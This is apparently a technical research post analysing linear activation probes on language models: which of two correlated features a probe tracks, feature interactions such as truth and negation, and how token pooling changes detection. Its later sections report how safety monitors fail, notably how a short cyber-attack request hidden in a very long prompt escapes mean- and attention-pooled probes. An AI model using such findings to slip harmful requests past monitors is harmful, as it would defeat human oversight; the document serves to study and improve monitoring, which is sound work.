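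They also found that a stronger penalty improved accuracy on the worst group in large models. The equal weighting explains this apparent conflict with the ridge formula, at least for linear classifiers. Under a strong penalty, a classifier points along the weighted class-mean difference. With four equally weighted groups, the companion cancels out of that difference, so the penalty helps. A strong penalty hurts when the loss doesn't weight the groups equally.

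A linear classifier can memorise training examples even when the intended feature is noiseless and there are fewer coordinates than examples. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an unpenalised logistic classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 coordinates. One coordinate equalled the label, another was a companion feature ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The classifier was right on every training example, but only about 30% accurate on new examples where the companion disagreed with the label.

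One theorem gives conditions under which a max-margin classifier relies more on an imperfectly correlated feature than on the perfect one. The imperfect feature must be large enough, and the number of training examples that break the correlation must be below both n/10 and d/(C log(3n)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of coordinates and C is a constant.

Puli and colleagues also prove that, with fewer coordinates than examples, a classifier that gives every example the same margin uses only the perfect feature. Max-margin training allows typical examples to have larger margins than exceptions, which happens whenever a classifier uses the companion. They therefore propose losses that penalise margins above a target. The squared loss in ridge regression already does this, so at λ = 0 it would recover the perfect feature exactly on their data. But a text's activation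 never contains the label free of noise, so squared loss with a light penalty is worth trying on a real probe but is not guaranteed to work.

### Number or share of counterexamples

The 37-feature experiment added counterexamples to the training data, which were passages from the two conflict cells labelled according to the weaker feature. Their effect on both probes and finetuned classifiers depended on how many there were, not on their share of the data.

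A pure mean-difference probe can't behave this way. Its score for English code is proportional to |a|² − ρ|c|², and ρ depends only on the share of exceptions. With |a| = 1 and |c| = 3, exceptions would have to exceed 44% of the data for the probe to follow code.

An unpenalised ridge probe with more coordinates than examples (d > n) can fit every label exactly by memorising whatever the two features leave unexplained. Each text's noise vector has a squared length of about σ²d, so using it to change that text's score by m adds about m²/(σ²d) to |w|². Among the probes that fit every label, ridge regression picks the one with the shortest w, and minimising |w|² gives the earlier formula with σ²d/n in place of σ² + λ. Having too few examples therefore acts like a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove a more general version, in which a larger effective penalty replaces λ, and their equation gives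 the same value here as λ goes to zero.

With k exceptions, 1 − ρ² is 4(k/n)(1 − k/n). The probe then follows code if

k(1 − k/n) > σ²d(ρ/|a|² − 1/|c|²)/4

When exceptions are rare, k/n is close to 0 and ρ is close to 1, so the size of the dataset drops out and only k matters. For the lengths and noise used above, in 4,096 dimensions:

| Training texts | Exceptions needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
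| 500 | 72 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 8% |
| 3,000 | 88 | 3% |

With six times as much data, the required number of exceptions rises by less than a quarter, so their required share of the data falls by almost four-fifths. Weaker features need many more exceptions. For example, halving the length of the code vector raises the limit for rare exceptions from about 91 to about 400, which is discouraging for features such as lying.

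Adding a penalty to the summed loss, as in scikit-learn with C held fixed, can have a similar effect. If the probe already fits typical texts well, more of them add almost nothing to the sum, while each misclassified exception adds a lot. With no penalty and far more texts than dimensions, the share of exceptions matters again, through log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)).

The tournament's probes seemed to point roughly along Δμ. If the effect of counterexamples really does depend on their number, a shortage of training passages relative to dimensions is a more likely reason for this than a strong penalty.

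Networks can also be affected by the proportion of exceptions, even when the number of exceptions is fixed. Nagarajan and colleagues built an image dataset in which the companion feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The number of exceptions stayed the same, and duplicates don't change the max-margin classifier, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the companion feature.

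Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this effect in linear classifiers to the slow convergence of gradient descent. Gradient descent starts in the direction of the difference between the class means, so it initially depends on the share. They prove that the companion's influence fades more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

### Adding a third cell

The 37-feature experiment also included classifiers trained on three of the four cells. Their training data included one whole conflict cell, labelled according to the weaker feature, and the remaining cell was used for testing. In the running example, adding English code to the training data leaves Spanish prose for testing.

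Across all 663 pairs, the third cell typically moved results by 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker feature. The classifiers got the fourth cell right in 69% of pairs, but failed systematically when the strength gap exceeded about 12.7 nats. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. It is unclear from the post's text whether these figures describe probes or finetuned classifiers. Since the two had different strengths, 12.7 nats isn't a reliable threshold for probes.

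A mean-difference probe would gain much less from the third cell. With equal numbers of texts in the three cells, the positives average b + a, because their Spanish and English contributions cancel, and the negatives average b − a − c. So Δμ = 2a + c, and the midpoint is b − c/2. Spanish prose lies at b − a + c, and for perpendicular vectors its score relative to the midpoint is

(2a + c)·(−a + 1.5c) = 1.5|c|² − 2|a|²

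The probe classifies Spanish prose correctly only if this is negative, which requires |a|² to exceed 0.75|c|². Without the third cell, |a|² would have to exceed |c|², so the counterexamples in that cell correct the classification only for pairs where |a|² is between 0.75|c|² and |c|².

A lightly penalised probe does far better. Language now varies among the positives, which adds (2/3)|c|² to the within-class variance along c. With lengths of 1 and 3, σ² = 0.1 and the same midpoint threshold, a ridge probe classifies most Spanish prose correctly for any λ below 0.94. Without noise, the max-margin classifier gives language no weight and classifies the fourth cell correctly whatever the lengths.

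The reported results fit a lightly penalised probe better than a mean-difference probe. A mean-difference probe would get the fourth cell right in 69% of pairs only if the squared lengths in most pairs were within a third of each other. The largest gap it could overcome would also vary, because it is a third of the weaker feature's strength. To overcome a gap of 12.7 nats, the weaker feature would need a strength of about 38 nats, which seems implausible for features that are outweighed in most pairs. But if the figures describe finetuned classifiers, they don't test either prediction.

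One result doesn't match what we would expect from either kind of probe. When the stronger feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak, adding the third cell barely changed the result. Under the additive model, adding this cell lowers a mean-difference probe's score for the fourth cell by 0.5|c|², so the strongest companion features should produce the largest shifts. Perhaps the model represents the weaker feature differently in leetspeak, so a contrast that the classifier learned in ordinary spelling doesn't carry over to the fourth cell.

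## Where does the additive model of activations break down?

The leetspeak result suggests that a feature's vector can depend on what else is in the text. The additive model rules this out, because it makes code shift the activation by the same amount in Spanish as in English. One more term removes the restriction:

x = b + s·a + t·c + s·t·d + noise

The vector d is the interaction term. Since s·t is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they disagree, the vector for code is a + d in Spanish and a − d in English. Two binary features have four combinations, and b, a, c and d can reproduce any four mean activations exactly. The additive model is the special case where d = 0.

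### An interaction that training data can't reveal

When the features are perfectly correlated, s·t = 1 for every training text. The two training cells have means b + d + a + c and b + d − a − c, so d adds to the baseline b in both. The class-mean difference is still 2(a + c), and the midpoint is b + d. More data from the same two cells would not separate d from b.

In both conflict cells s·t = −1, which puts their activations 2d away from where the additive model would predict. With w = a + c and the threshold at the training midpoint, the mean scores are

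English code: (|a|² − |c|²) − 2(a + c)·d

Spanish prose: −(|a|² − |c|²) − 2(a + c)·d

The interaction shifts both scores by the same amount in the same direction. Let a = (1, 0), c = (0, 3) and d = (0, 5/3), so that (a + c)·d = 5:

| | d = 0 | d = (0, 5/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of English code | −8 | −18 |
| Score of Spanish prose | +8 | −2 |
| Average evidence for language | 8 | 8 |

Without the interaction, the probe classifies both conflict cells, Spanish prose and English code, by language. With it, the probe classifies both as prose. This is correct for Spanish prose, where the probe now follows the code feature, and wrong for English code, where it still follows language. But the average evidence for language across the two cells is 8, in the score's units, with or without the interaction, because the interaction adds as much evidence in one cell as it subtracts in the other. An AUROC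 computed on the two cells doesn't change either, because the interaction shifts both cells' scores by the same amount and so preserves their order.

The winner differs between the two cells whenever 2|(a + c)·d| is greater than the difference between |a|² and |c|², so a small interaction is enough if the features are nearly tied.

### The gap between conflict cells

The 37-feature experiment measured each contest by averaging the two conflict cells in this way, so its good fit to one strength per feature doesn't rule out sizeable interactions. The log-odds for the winning feature differed between the two cells by 1.3 nats at the median and 1.8 nats on average, though it's unclear from the post whether these figures describe probes or finetuned classifiers. A gap of 1.3 nats puts each cell 0.65 nats from the average. That matters little when the margin is 5 to 20 nats, but in a near tie it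 could make the two cells favor different features.

The author tried to predict which cell would have the larger margin from the strengths of the two features and their overlap, but could not. This is expected if interactions cause the gap, because the gap's sign then depends on (a + c)·d, and neither the strengths nor the overlap measures d.

However, a gap doesn't prove an interaction. A misplaced intercept also moves both conflict scores together, and any other difference between the training cells and the conflict cells would do the same. At least one such difference existed, because the author matched passage lengths only in the conflict cells.

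Interactions between the two features are also an unlikely cause of the slight bend in the relation between strengths and margins, since d cancels before anyone fits the strengths. The logarithmic growth of penalised scores is still the simpler explanation. The fit would be worse if a feature's vector changed from one pair to the next. For example, the contests between code and prose used only programming topics, and hedging may have a different vector in texts about programming than in texts about diet, in which case no single strength for hedging could be right in every contest.

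### Truth and negation

The best-documented interaction in language models involves truth. Several researchers found that a probe trained to separate true from false affirmative statements fails on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with a model of two vectors. They write the activation at the end of a statement as

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

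where τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the mean for statements with the same topic and polarity. This is the interaction model with a = t_G and d = t_P. The vector for negation itself, c, is part of μ.

The product τ·p has a plain meaning. "Chicago is not in Madagascar" is true and negated, so τ·p = −1, and the claim without the "not" is false. In general τ·p is +1 exactly when the claim without the negation is true. As long as every training statement is affirmative, this second feature is perfectly correlated with truth, and the probe can follow either one. For a mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements, w = t_G + t_P, and its response to truth in negated statements is

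(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

This is the length rule again. An interaction with a property that never varies in training acts as one more correlated feature.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two vectors by least squares on activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, using statements on six topics and their negations. Along t_G, true and false statements separated with an AUROC of 0.98, whatever their polarity. Along t_P, the AUROC was near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones. They also subtracted μ from the activations, averaged them over true and over false statements for each topic and polarity, and found the directions along which these averages varied most. The first direction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with t_G, and the second had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with t_P. That order suggests that t_G is somewhat longer than t_P. If so, a probe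 trained on affirmative statements should do poorly on negated ones without completely reversing true and false. This fits their finding that the affirmative direction separated true and false negated statements badly.

Training the probe on both polarities solves this problem. Logistic regression trained this way was 94.6% accurate on unseen topics, slightly better than the method Bürger and colleagues designed around the two vectors (93.9%). They found no third direction of comparable size when they added statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Bürger and colleagues note that these results only show that truth takes up at least two dimensions, and that other kinds of statement might add more.

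### Do models represent the exclusive-or of arbitrary features?

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is present, or s·t = −1. Under the additive model, texts where XOR is true and texts where it is false have the same mean activation, b. If the noise is also the same in every cell, a linear probe for XOR can be at most 75% accurate on a balanced grid, because a threshold can get three of the four cells right but never all four. If the features interact, the two means differ by 2d, and a probe along d can do better. An XOR probe with accuracy well above 75% is therefore a sign that d is not zero.

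The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports linear probes that detect the XOR of two features. Its author expected to refute the claim that language models represent XORs even of features they have no reason to combine. The main test put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about cities, half of them negated, and trained probes on LLaMA-2-13B to detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. These probes, and others for similar pairs, had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, probes could still detect each word separately, but the XOR probe did not beat the 75% baseline. The interaction between the features therefore comes from what the model learned, not just from its thousands of dimensions.

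Commenters on the post reported less favourable results. One tested a different model, using the name prefix and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached only 75%, though the commenter had low confidence in this early result. Another reported that XOR probes on the small model Pythia-70M exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and at one stage of training. So the evidence supports the claim about XORs for some conspicuous features in some models, but not for arbitrary features.

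Commenters also disagreed about why XORs would appear. One suggestion is that the features interfere with each other. If the same attention heads carry information about both features, each is represented slightly differently when the other is present, which would make d non-zero even if the model had no use for XOR. Another suggestion is that a model computes many combinations of features early on because some may be useful in later layers.

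For someone training a probe, the size of d matters more than its origin. The post points out that if XOR directions were as prominent as those of the original features, almost any change in the data would reduce a probe's accuracy to chance. The formula above gives the same result, since |a|² − |d|² = 0 when the lengths are equal. But if a is twice as long as d and perpendicular to it, the mean score of a positive, measured from the midpoint of its own condition, only falls from 5 to 3. One commenter argued that the probe could then still classify everything correctly, but with less confidence. The post's experiments include both outcomes. A probe for truth trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but one trained on affirmative statements transferred poorly to negated ones.

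### Decodable factors in curved representations

When a factor is continuous, such as the position of an object in an image, interactions can curve the whole representation. Moving the object by the same distance in the same direction then changes the activation by a different vector depending on where the object started. A linear probe may still read the position accurately, because curvature perpendicular to its weight vector doesn't affect its output.

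Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that high probe accuracy is weak evidence that a factor has a simple linear representation, because a classical result shows that almost any smooth target can be read out linearly from a large enough collection of random nonlinear functions. In addition to the usual forward test, which predicts the factors from the activation, they propose a reverse test that predicts the whole activation linearly from the factors and measures R² over all its coordinates together.

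In a simulation, they passed two factors through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network. With random weights, the network's activations gave almost perfect forward prediction once it had about 100 units. Plots of the activations showed a curved surface. After training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the surface was flat. The table compares these networks, at a width of 1,024 units, with DINOv3-B/16, an image model, on cartoon scenes where the factors are the positions of people and animals:

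| | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Simulation, trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DINOv3-B/16, random weights | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| DINOv3-B/16, pretrained | 0.88 | 0.18 |

(Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raises the forward R² of the randomly weighted DINOv3 to 0.66.)

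A low reverse R² doesn't by itself show curvature, because the activation also varies for reasons unrelated to the chosen factors. In an exactly additive representation with one binary feature of length 3 and a noise variance of 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, a probe can detect the feature with 99.9% accuracy, but the reverse R² is 9/(9 + 4,096), or 0.2%.

Kutluozen and colleagues partly correct for this by measuring explained variance as a share of the maximum possible. Predictions from r independent factors span at most r dimensions, so they can't explain more variance than the r directions in which the activations vary most. In the additive example, this ceiling is 10/4,105, and the feature reaches 90% of it. On one of the two visual styles in their cartoon data, the pretrained DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the randomly weighted version reached 5%. On photographs of faces, pretrained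 models reached 28% to 36%, compared with 7% to 11% for models with random weights.

All six pretrained vision transformers tested on the cartoon scenes had a higher reverse R² than the same networks with random weights. The pattern was less consistent on standard sets of simple rendered images, where pretraining sometimes improved forward prediction but lowered reverse R². Larger DINOv3 models also had better forward prediction but lower reverse R², which fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest. The drop could mean more curvature, but it may also be that larger models represent more things besides position.

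Kutluozen and colleagues' transfer test is closer to a test for interactions. They trained probes for position on scenes in one visual style and tested them on scenes in another, after centring each style's activations separately. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 with random weights. They emphasise that the advantage of pretraining survived the change of style. But even with the pretrained model's predictions rescaled for the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so the vectors for position depend substantially on style. Kutluozen and colleagues did not run these tests on language models.

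### Tests on new combinations of features

Neuroscientists use the same kind of test on brain recordings and call it cross-condition generalisation performance, which Kutluozen and colleagues credit to Bernardi and colleagues. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that ordinary cross-validation holds out some trials from every condition, whereas this test holds out whole conditions. In the running example, one would train a probe on Spanish code and Spanish prose and test it on English code and English prose. Language doesn't vary in training, so it can't stand in for code. A mean-difference probe transfers with a positive response if |a| is greater than |d|.

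A score below 0.5 means the direction reverses, as it can with negation. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, for example, a classifier learned to tell from neural activity whether a participant was on the left or the right. When applied to the position of the prey, it scored 0.73 for the prey the participant chose to pursue and 0.32 for the prey they did not choose.

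*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes can fail on new combinations of features even when activations are exactly additive, with no interaction between features, if the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose code, Spanish and slang have vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, and each text contains two of the three, each at an intensity between 0 and 1. The probe has to detect code with an intensity above 0.5. In training, every text contains Spanish with either code or slang.

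A weight vector perpendicular to the Spanish vector classifies every training text correctly. But the three vectors add up to zero, so this probe's response to slang is the negative of its response to code. Slang and code never occur together in training, so the negative response causes no errors there. On texts that contain both, slang cancels some or all of the score for code. If the intensities are uniformly distributed, the probe misses three-quarters of the positives and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, even though the example has no noise and no interaction.

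The activations still contain the information, and a nonlinear method can recover it by finding the few features that best reconstruct each activation. In simulations with up to 500 features, such a method was 92% accurate on new combinations when it learned the feature vectors from data, compared with 83% for a linear probe. When given the true vectors, the nonlinear method was about 97% accurate. With many more features, it could no longer learn the vectors well, and the linear probe did better.

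Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not test new combinations in a real language model, because they knew of no public benchmark of natural text in which known combinations are withheld. Their comparison on Gemma-2-2B used ordinary held-out texts, where the sparse method averaged 95.8% and the linear probe 95.6%. The later 37-feature experiment used four-cell grids with two combinations withheld from each, and these grids could be used to run the missing test.

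### From two features to six

When the 37-feature experiment was extended to six features at once, the strengths measured in pairs did not carry over cleanly. Probes and finetuned classifiers agreed less than before, by an amount that depended on which layer's activations the probe used. The post gives few details, so it is hard to tell why.

Even without any interactions, there is a reason to expect trouble. Suppose six binary features all agree with the label in training. The mean-difference probe is the sum of their vectors. On a text where the first feature is present and the other five are absent, its score is

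|a₁|² − |a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅ + a₆|²

If a₁ has length 2 and the other five vectors have length 1, the first feature outweighs each of the others by 4 to 1. The other five together outweigh it by 5 to 4 if the vectors are perpendicular, and by 15 to 4 if the five have cosines of 0.5 with each other. Overlap cancels when two features are compared, but not when one is compared with several. Predicting the result therefore requires the angles between the vectors as well as one strength per feature.

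### How to check additivity

With texts from all four cells, we can estimate the code vector separately in each language. Half the difference between the mean activations of Spanish code and Spanish prose estimates a + d, and the same calculation in English estimates a − d. The term d is half the difference between these two vectors, and it is zero if the model is additive.

A natural way to compare the two estimates is to take the cosine between them. Neuroscientists use a related measure, the parallelism score. In *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, a very high score indicates that a linear classifier can recognise an action's effect even for pairs of observations it was not trained on.

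In high dimensions, sampling noise can make this cosine misleadingly low. With 100 texts per cell, 4,096 dimensions, a noise variance of 1 and a vector of length 3, each estimate contains noise with a squared length of about 20, so the expected cosine is only about 0.3 even if d is zero. A better approach is to split the texts in half, estimate d from each half, and take the inner product of the two estimates. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the inner product equals |d|² on average.

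For a particular probe, only the part of d along w matters, and measuring it takes far fewer texts. Score new texts from all four cells, average the scores within each cell, and compute

w·d = (Spanish code + English prose − English code − Spanish prose)/4

The intercept cancels, so a misplaced threshold can't be mistaken for an interaction. In the example at the start of this section, the four averages are 10, −10, −18 and −2, which gives w·d = 5, so the interaction shifts each conflict cell by 10. Because this shift is larger than the average margin of 8, the probe follows a different feature in each conflict cell.

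## How does pooling over tokens change what a probe detects?

The check for additivity and every derivation so far require one score per text. But a language model computes one activation per token, so anyone building a probe must choose a rule for combining the activations, called pooling. This rule changes the lengths of the feature vectors, so it can change which of two correlated features the probe tracks.

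### Four ways to pool

Let x₁, …, x_T be the activations of a text's T tokens. Leaving out the intercept, the four most common rules are:

| Pooling | Score of the text |
|---|---|
| Mean | average of w·xⱼ over all tokens |
| Last token | w·x_T |
| Maximum | largest w·xⱼ |
| Attention | Σ αⱼ(v·xⱼ), with αⱼ proportional to e^(q·xⱼ) |

In attention pooling, the token weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1. A learned query vector q determines the weights, and a second learned vector v determines each token's score. If q = 0, all tokens have equal weight and the rule becomes mean pooling. Some attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs.

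A probe can pool the activations and score the result, or score each token and pool the scores. With mean pooling, both orders give the same score for a given w, because the mean of w·xⱼ equals the dot product of w and the mean activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scores each token first, which also provides token scores that researchers can display as a heatmap. However, training on each token as a separate example usually gives a different w than training on mean activations, because the within-class covariance then includes differences between tokens of the same text.

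With max pooling, the order of pooling and scoring matters even when w is fixed. Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and w = (1, −1). Scoring each token first gives 3 and −3, so the maximum is 3. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes taking the maximum of each coordinate first. In this example, that gives (3, 3), which is not the activation of either token and has a score of 0.

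*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares pooling before and after a small nonlinear network that detects hallucinations. With LLaMA-3.3-70B on trivia questions, maximum pooling had an AUROC of 0.880 when pooling came first and 0.937 when the network processed each token first. The AUROC for mean pooling barely changed (0.913 and 0.911). Below, "maximum pooling" means taking the largest token score.

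A direction fitted under one pooling rule may not work as well under another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token did worse in all six comparisons when scored by maximum pooling, losing up to 0.10 AUROC. This is evidence against mixing the rules, but not against maximum pooling itself, because the experiment didn't include directions fitted on all tokens.

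### How averaging shortens a feature vector

Suppose a feature affects a fraction f of a text's tokens, and its vector on those tokens is a. Its vector in the mean activation is then f·a, so its strength, measured as squared length, is f²|a|². A feature on one token in 200 is therefore 40,000 times weaker in the mean than a feature on every token, if their vectors on the affected tokens are equally long. To be equally strong, the rarer feature would need a vector 200 times as long.

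In one example, the positives are 200-token Spanish texts with a string planted on one token, and the negatives are English texts without the string. There is no noise, so each Spanish token has activation (1, 0) and each English token has (−1, 0). The string adds (0, 20) to its token, which is ten times as large as the change from English to Spanish.

| | Mean pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|
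| Difference between classes, language | 2 | 2 |
| Difference between classes, string | 0.1 | 20 |
| Weight vector | (2, 0.1) | (1, 10) |
| Spanish text without the string | +2 | −99 |
| English text with the string | −2 | +99 |
| Feature the probe follows | language | string |

(The scores are relative to the midpoint between the two training classes. The weights for maximum pooling are those that separate the classes furthest for their length.)

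Both columns use the same activations and labels, so only the pooling determines which feature the probe follows. With last-token pooling, the result would depend on how far each feature moves the final token's activation, and the fraction of affected tokens would matter only indirectly.

### How averaging reduces noise

Averaging also reduces noise. If each token has independent noise with variance σ² in every direction, the mean activation has noise with variance σ²/T. The squared length of the feature vector divided by this variance is

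f²T|a|²/σ²

If k tokens are affected, f = k/T, so this signal-to-noise ratio is k²/T times that of a single affected token. For a text of 200 tokens:

| Affected tokens | Squared length of pooled vector | Signal-to-noise ratio, relative to one affected token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000025 \|a\|² | 0.005 |
| 14 | 0.005 \|a\|² | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.25 \|a\|² | 50 |
| 200 | \|a\|² | 200 |

So averaging beats probing one affected token when k exceeds √T, or about 14 tokens here. If |a| is a fifth of σ, the best probe on a single affected token is 58% accurate. The best probe on the mean of all 200 tokens is 99.8% accurate if every token is affected, but only about 51% accurate if just one is.

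Averaging over just the affected tokens would give a still higher ratio, k times that of one token, but the probe would first have to find them. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) studies this problem with a weak signal added to a different subset of noisy tokens in each text.

Pooling doesn't average out noise that all of a text's tokens share, such as the effect of its topic. If this shared noise has 1% of the variance of the token noise, accuracy in the example with 200 affected tokens falls from 99.8% to 95%, and it can't exceed 97.7% however long the text is.

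Reducing the noise can change which feature a probe follows when the features are imperfectly correlated. If the correlation is perfect and the noise is equal in every direction, reducing the noise raises both strengths by the same factor, so the probe follows the same feature as before. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.9 and vectors of length 1 for code and 3 for language, an unpenalised probe followed code only if the noise variance was below 0.24. If both features affect every token and the token noise has variance 20, the pooled variance is 0.4 for texts of 50 tokens and 0.1 for texts of 200, so a probe trained on the short texts would follow language and one trained on the long texts would follow code.

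### How attention spreads a mark

The f² rule counts every token whose activation changes, which can be many more than the tokens that contain the mark. In most language models, attention at each layer lets a token take in information from earlier tokens but not later ones. A string in the middle of a text can therefore change the activations of every token after it. *Follow the Features* (2026) points out that only the last token can draw on the whole text.

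A planted string can contribute more to the mean through small effects on later tokens than through its own token. Suppose the string shifts its own token by 20 and each of the next 100 tokens by 0.5 in the same direction. In a mean over 200 tokens, its own token contributes 20/200 = 0.1 and the later tokens contribute 100 × 0.5/200 = 0.25. The total shift is 0.35, and its squared length is about 12 times that of the shift from the string's own token alone.

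Some evidence suggests that this kind of spreading is common. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on activations averaged over all tokens detected a concept the model had been told to avoid, with an AUROC of 0.919. But that average includes the instruction, so a strong signal on the few tokens that name the concept might be enough to produce this result. Averaging only the tokens after the instruction would be a better test of spreading.

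*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds different evidence in probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. Probes that read a random token of the response were about as robust to new kinds of data as probes that read the last one, which suggests that more than a few tokens carry the information. Probes that averaged over the response's tokens were more robust than either.

### Evidence from the 37 features

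The f² rule fits the high ranking of language and leetspeak in the 37-feature experiment, whose main probe used mean pooling. The features also include a fixed opening sentence and a fixed closing sentence. If attention spreads marks forward, the opening sentence should be stronger than the closing one for this probe, because it can affect the whole passage.

Dilution from pooling may partly explain why the safety features were weak, but it is unlikely to be the main reason. A passage counted as lying if it contained at least one clearly false claim, and as referring to its writer as an AI if it did so at least once, so either feature could affect only a small share of the tokens. If lying went from a fifth of the tokens to all of them, its squared length would grow 25-fold. Yet intensifying the losing feature, which for lying meant making every sentence false, barely changed the probes.

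Activation differences at the decision token, the one just before the finetuned classifier's answer, predicted the strengths of features in those classifiers better than differences in the passage average did (0.85 compared with 0.63). Probes on three larger models showed the same pattern:

| Where the probe reads | Rank correlation with strengths in finetuned Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|
| Average over the passage | 0.65 to 0.71 |
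| Decision token | 0.86 to 0.89 |

One likely reason is that attention can carry information about a planted string to the decision token without diluting it, whereas averaging over the passage gives the string little weight. This would also explain why planted strings had a much stronger effect on finetuned classifiers than on passage-averaged probes. However, the two measurements differ in prompt as well as position, since only the decision-token prompt includes the question. A probe on the last token of the passage alone would separate the two effects.

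When the prompt named the feature to classify by, finetuned classifiers relied on it more in most of the 1,326 conditions. They relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when these were named, perhaps because they already relied on them almost as much as they could.

The instruction barely changed the passage-averaged probe or the activations of the passage tokens, even though it came before the passage and every passage token could attend to it. If the instruction had added the same vector to every passage, that vector would have cancelled from Δμ. To change which feature the probe follows, the instruction would have to lengthen the named feature's vector or shorten its companion's. A probe at the decision token might respond more, because the finetuned results show that the instruction can affect the model's answer there.

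### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

Comparisons of pooling methods on monitoring tasks mostly measure accuracy, often on data that differ from the training set. They seldom test which of two correlated features a probe detects.

In the most extreme test of dilution, Kramár and colleagues ran their cyber-attack probes on requests hidden among code repositories, in prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. A 90-token request in a 900,000-token prompt has f = 0.0001. All but one of the probes below were trained only on short prompts.

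| Probe | Missed attacks in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Maximum in each head | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention in short windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of pooling, because the second method takes the weights of a trained mean probe and changes only how it combines the scores at test time. Its moving average gives the current token a weight of one half, the previous token a quarter, and so on, so the result is close to maximum pooling. This change almost eliminates missed attacks but causes many more false alarms.

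Longer texts make attention pooling more likely to miss a relevant token and maximum pooling more likely to raise a false alarm. In attention pooling, if one token's score q·x is g higher than the score shared by the other T − 1 tokens, its weight is e^g/(e^g + T − 1). With g = 8, that weight is 94% in a 200-token text but only 0.3% in a 900,000-token text. In maximum pooling, if each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the probability of a false alarm is 0.02% for a 200-token text and 59% for a 900,000-token text. In one test, a maximum-pooling probe with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

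In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks. This suggests dilution, although they write in one place that attention probes trigger too often on long inputs. The last probe in the table averages within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average, which limits both dilution and the influence of single noisy tokens.

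This experiment tests accuracy on new kinds of input and doesn't vary a companion feature systematically. The closest it comes to a conflict cell is a set of hard negatives, which are harmless conversations about cybersecurity. The mean probe wrongly flagged 8% of them, and the probe using the maximum of a moving average wrongly flagged 75%. A few phrases about hacking may be enough to trigger the second probe. But it also caught 95% of malicious conversations, compared with 37% for the mean probe, so it may instead give higher scores to all long conversations. Comparing the probes' AUROCs on the two sets would distinguish these explanations.

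### Detecting high-stakes conversations

Averaging does much better when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which the model's response could lead to significant harm. The training texts were synthetic, while most of the test texts came from real medical records, conversations and other human sources. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a softmax rule between mean and maximum pooling did best, with only small differences between them, while last-token probes were consistently poor. The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 over six test datasets.

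McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on every token, and that only the three best pooling rules take all of them into account. This explanation is incomplete, because the last token can attend to the whole conversation. The model may not need to collect information about the stakes at that token, at least in a form that a linear probe can read at the chosen layer.

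The comparison of pooling rules tests only accuracy, but two other parts of the study bear on correlated features. Before training, McKenzie and colleagues removed texts dominated by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial". They also trained the attention probe on subsets of the data, such as a single language or tone, and tested it on others. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But a probe can't learn to use a feature in place of the intended one if that feature never varies in training. The check therefore shows that the probe transfers between languages and tones, but doesn't show which feature it would follow if language or tone were correlated with the stakes.

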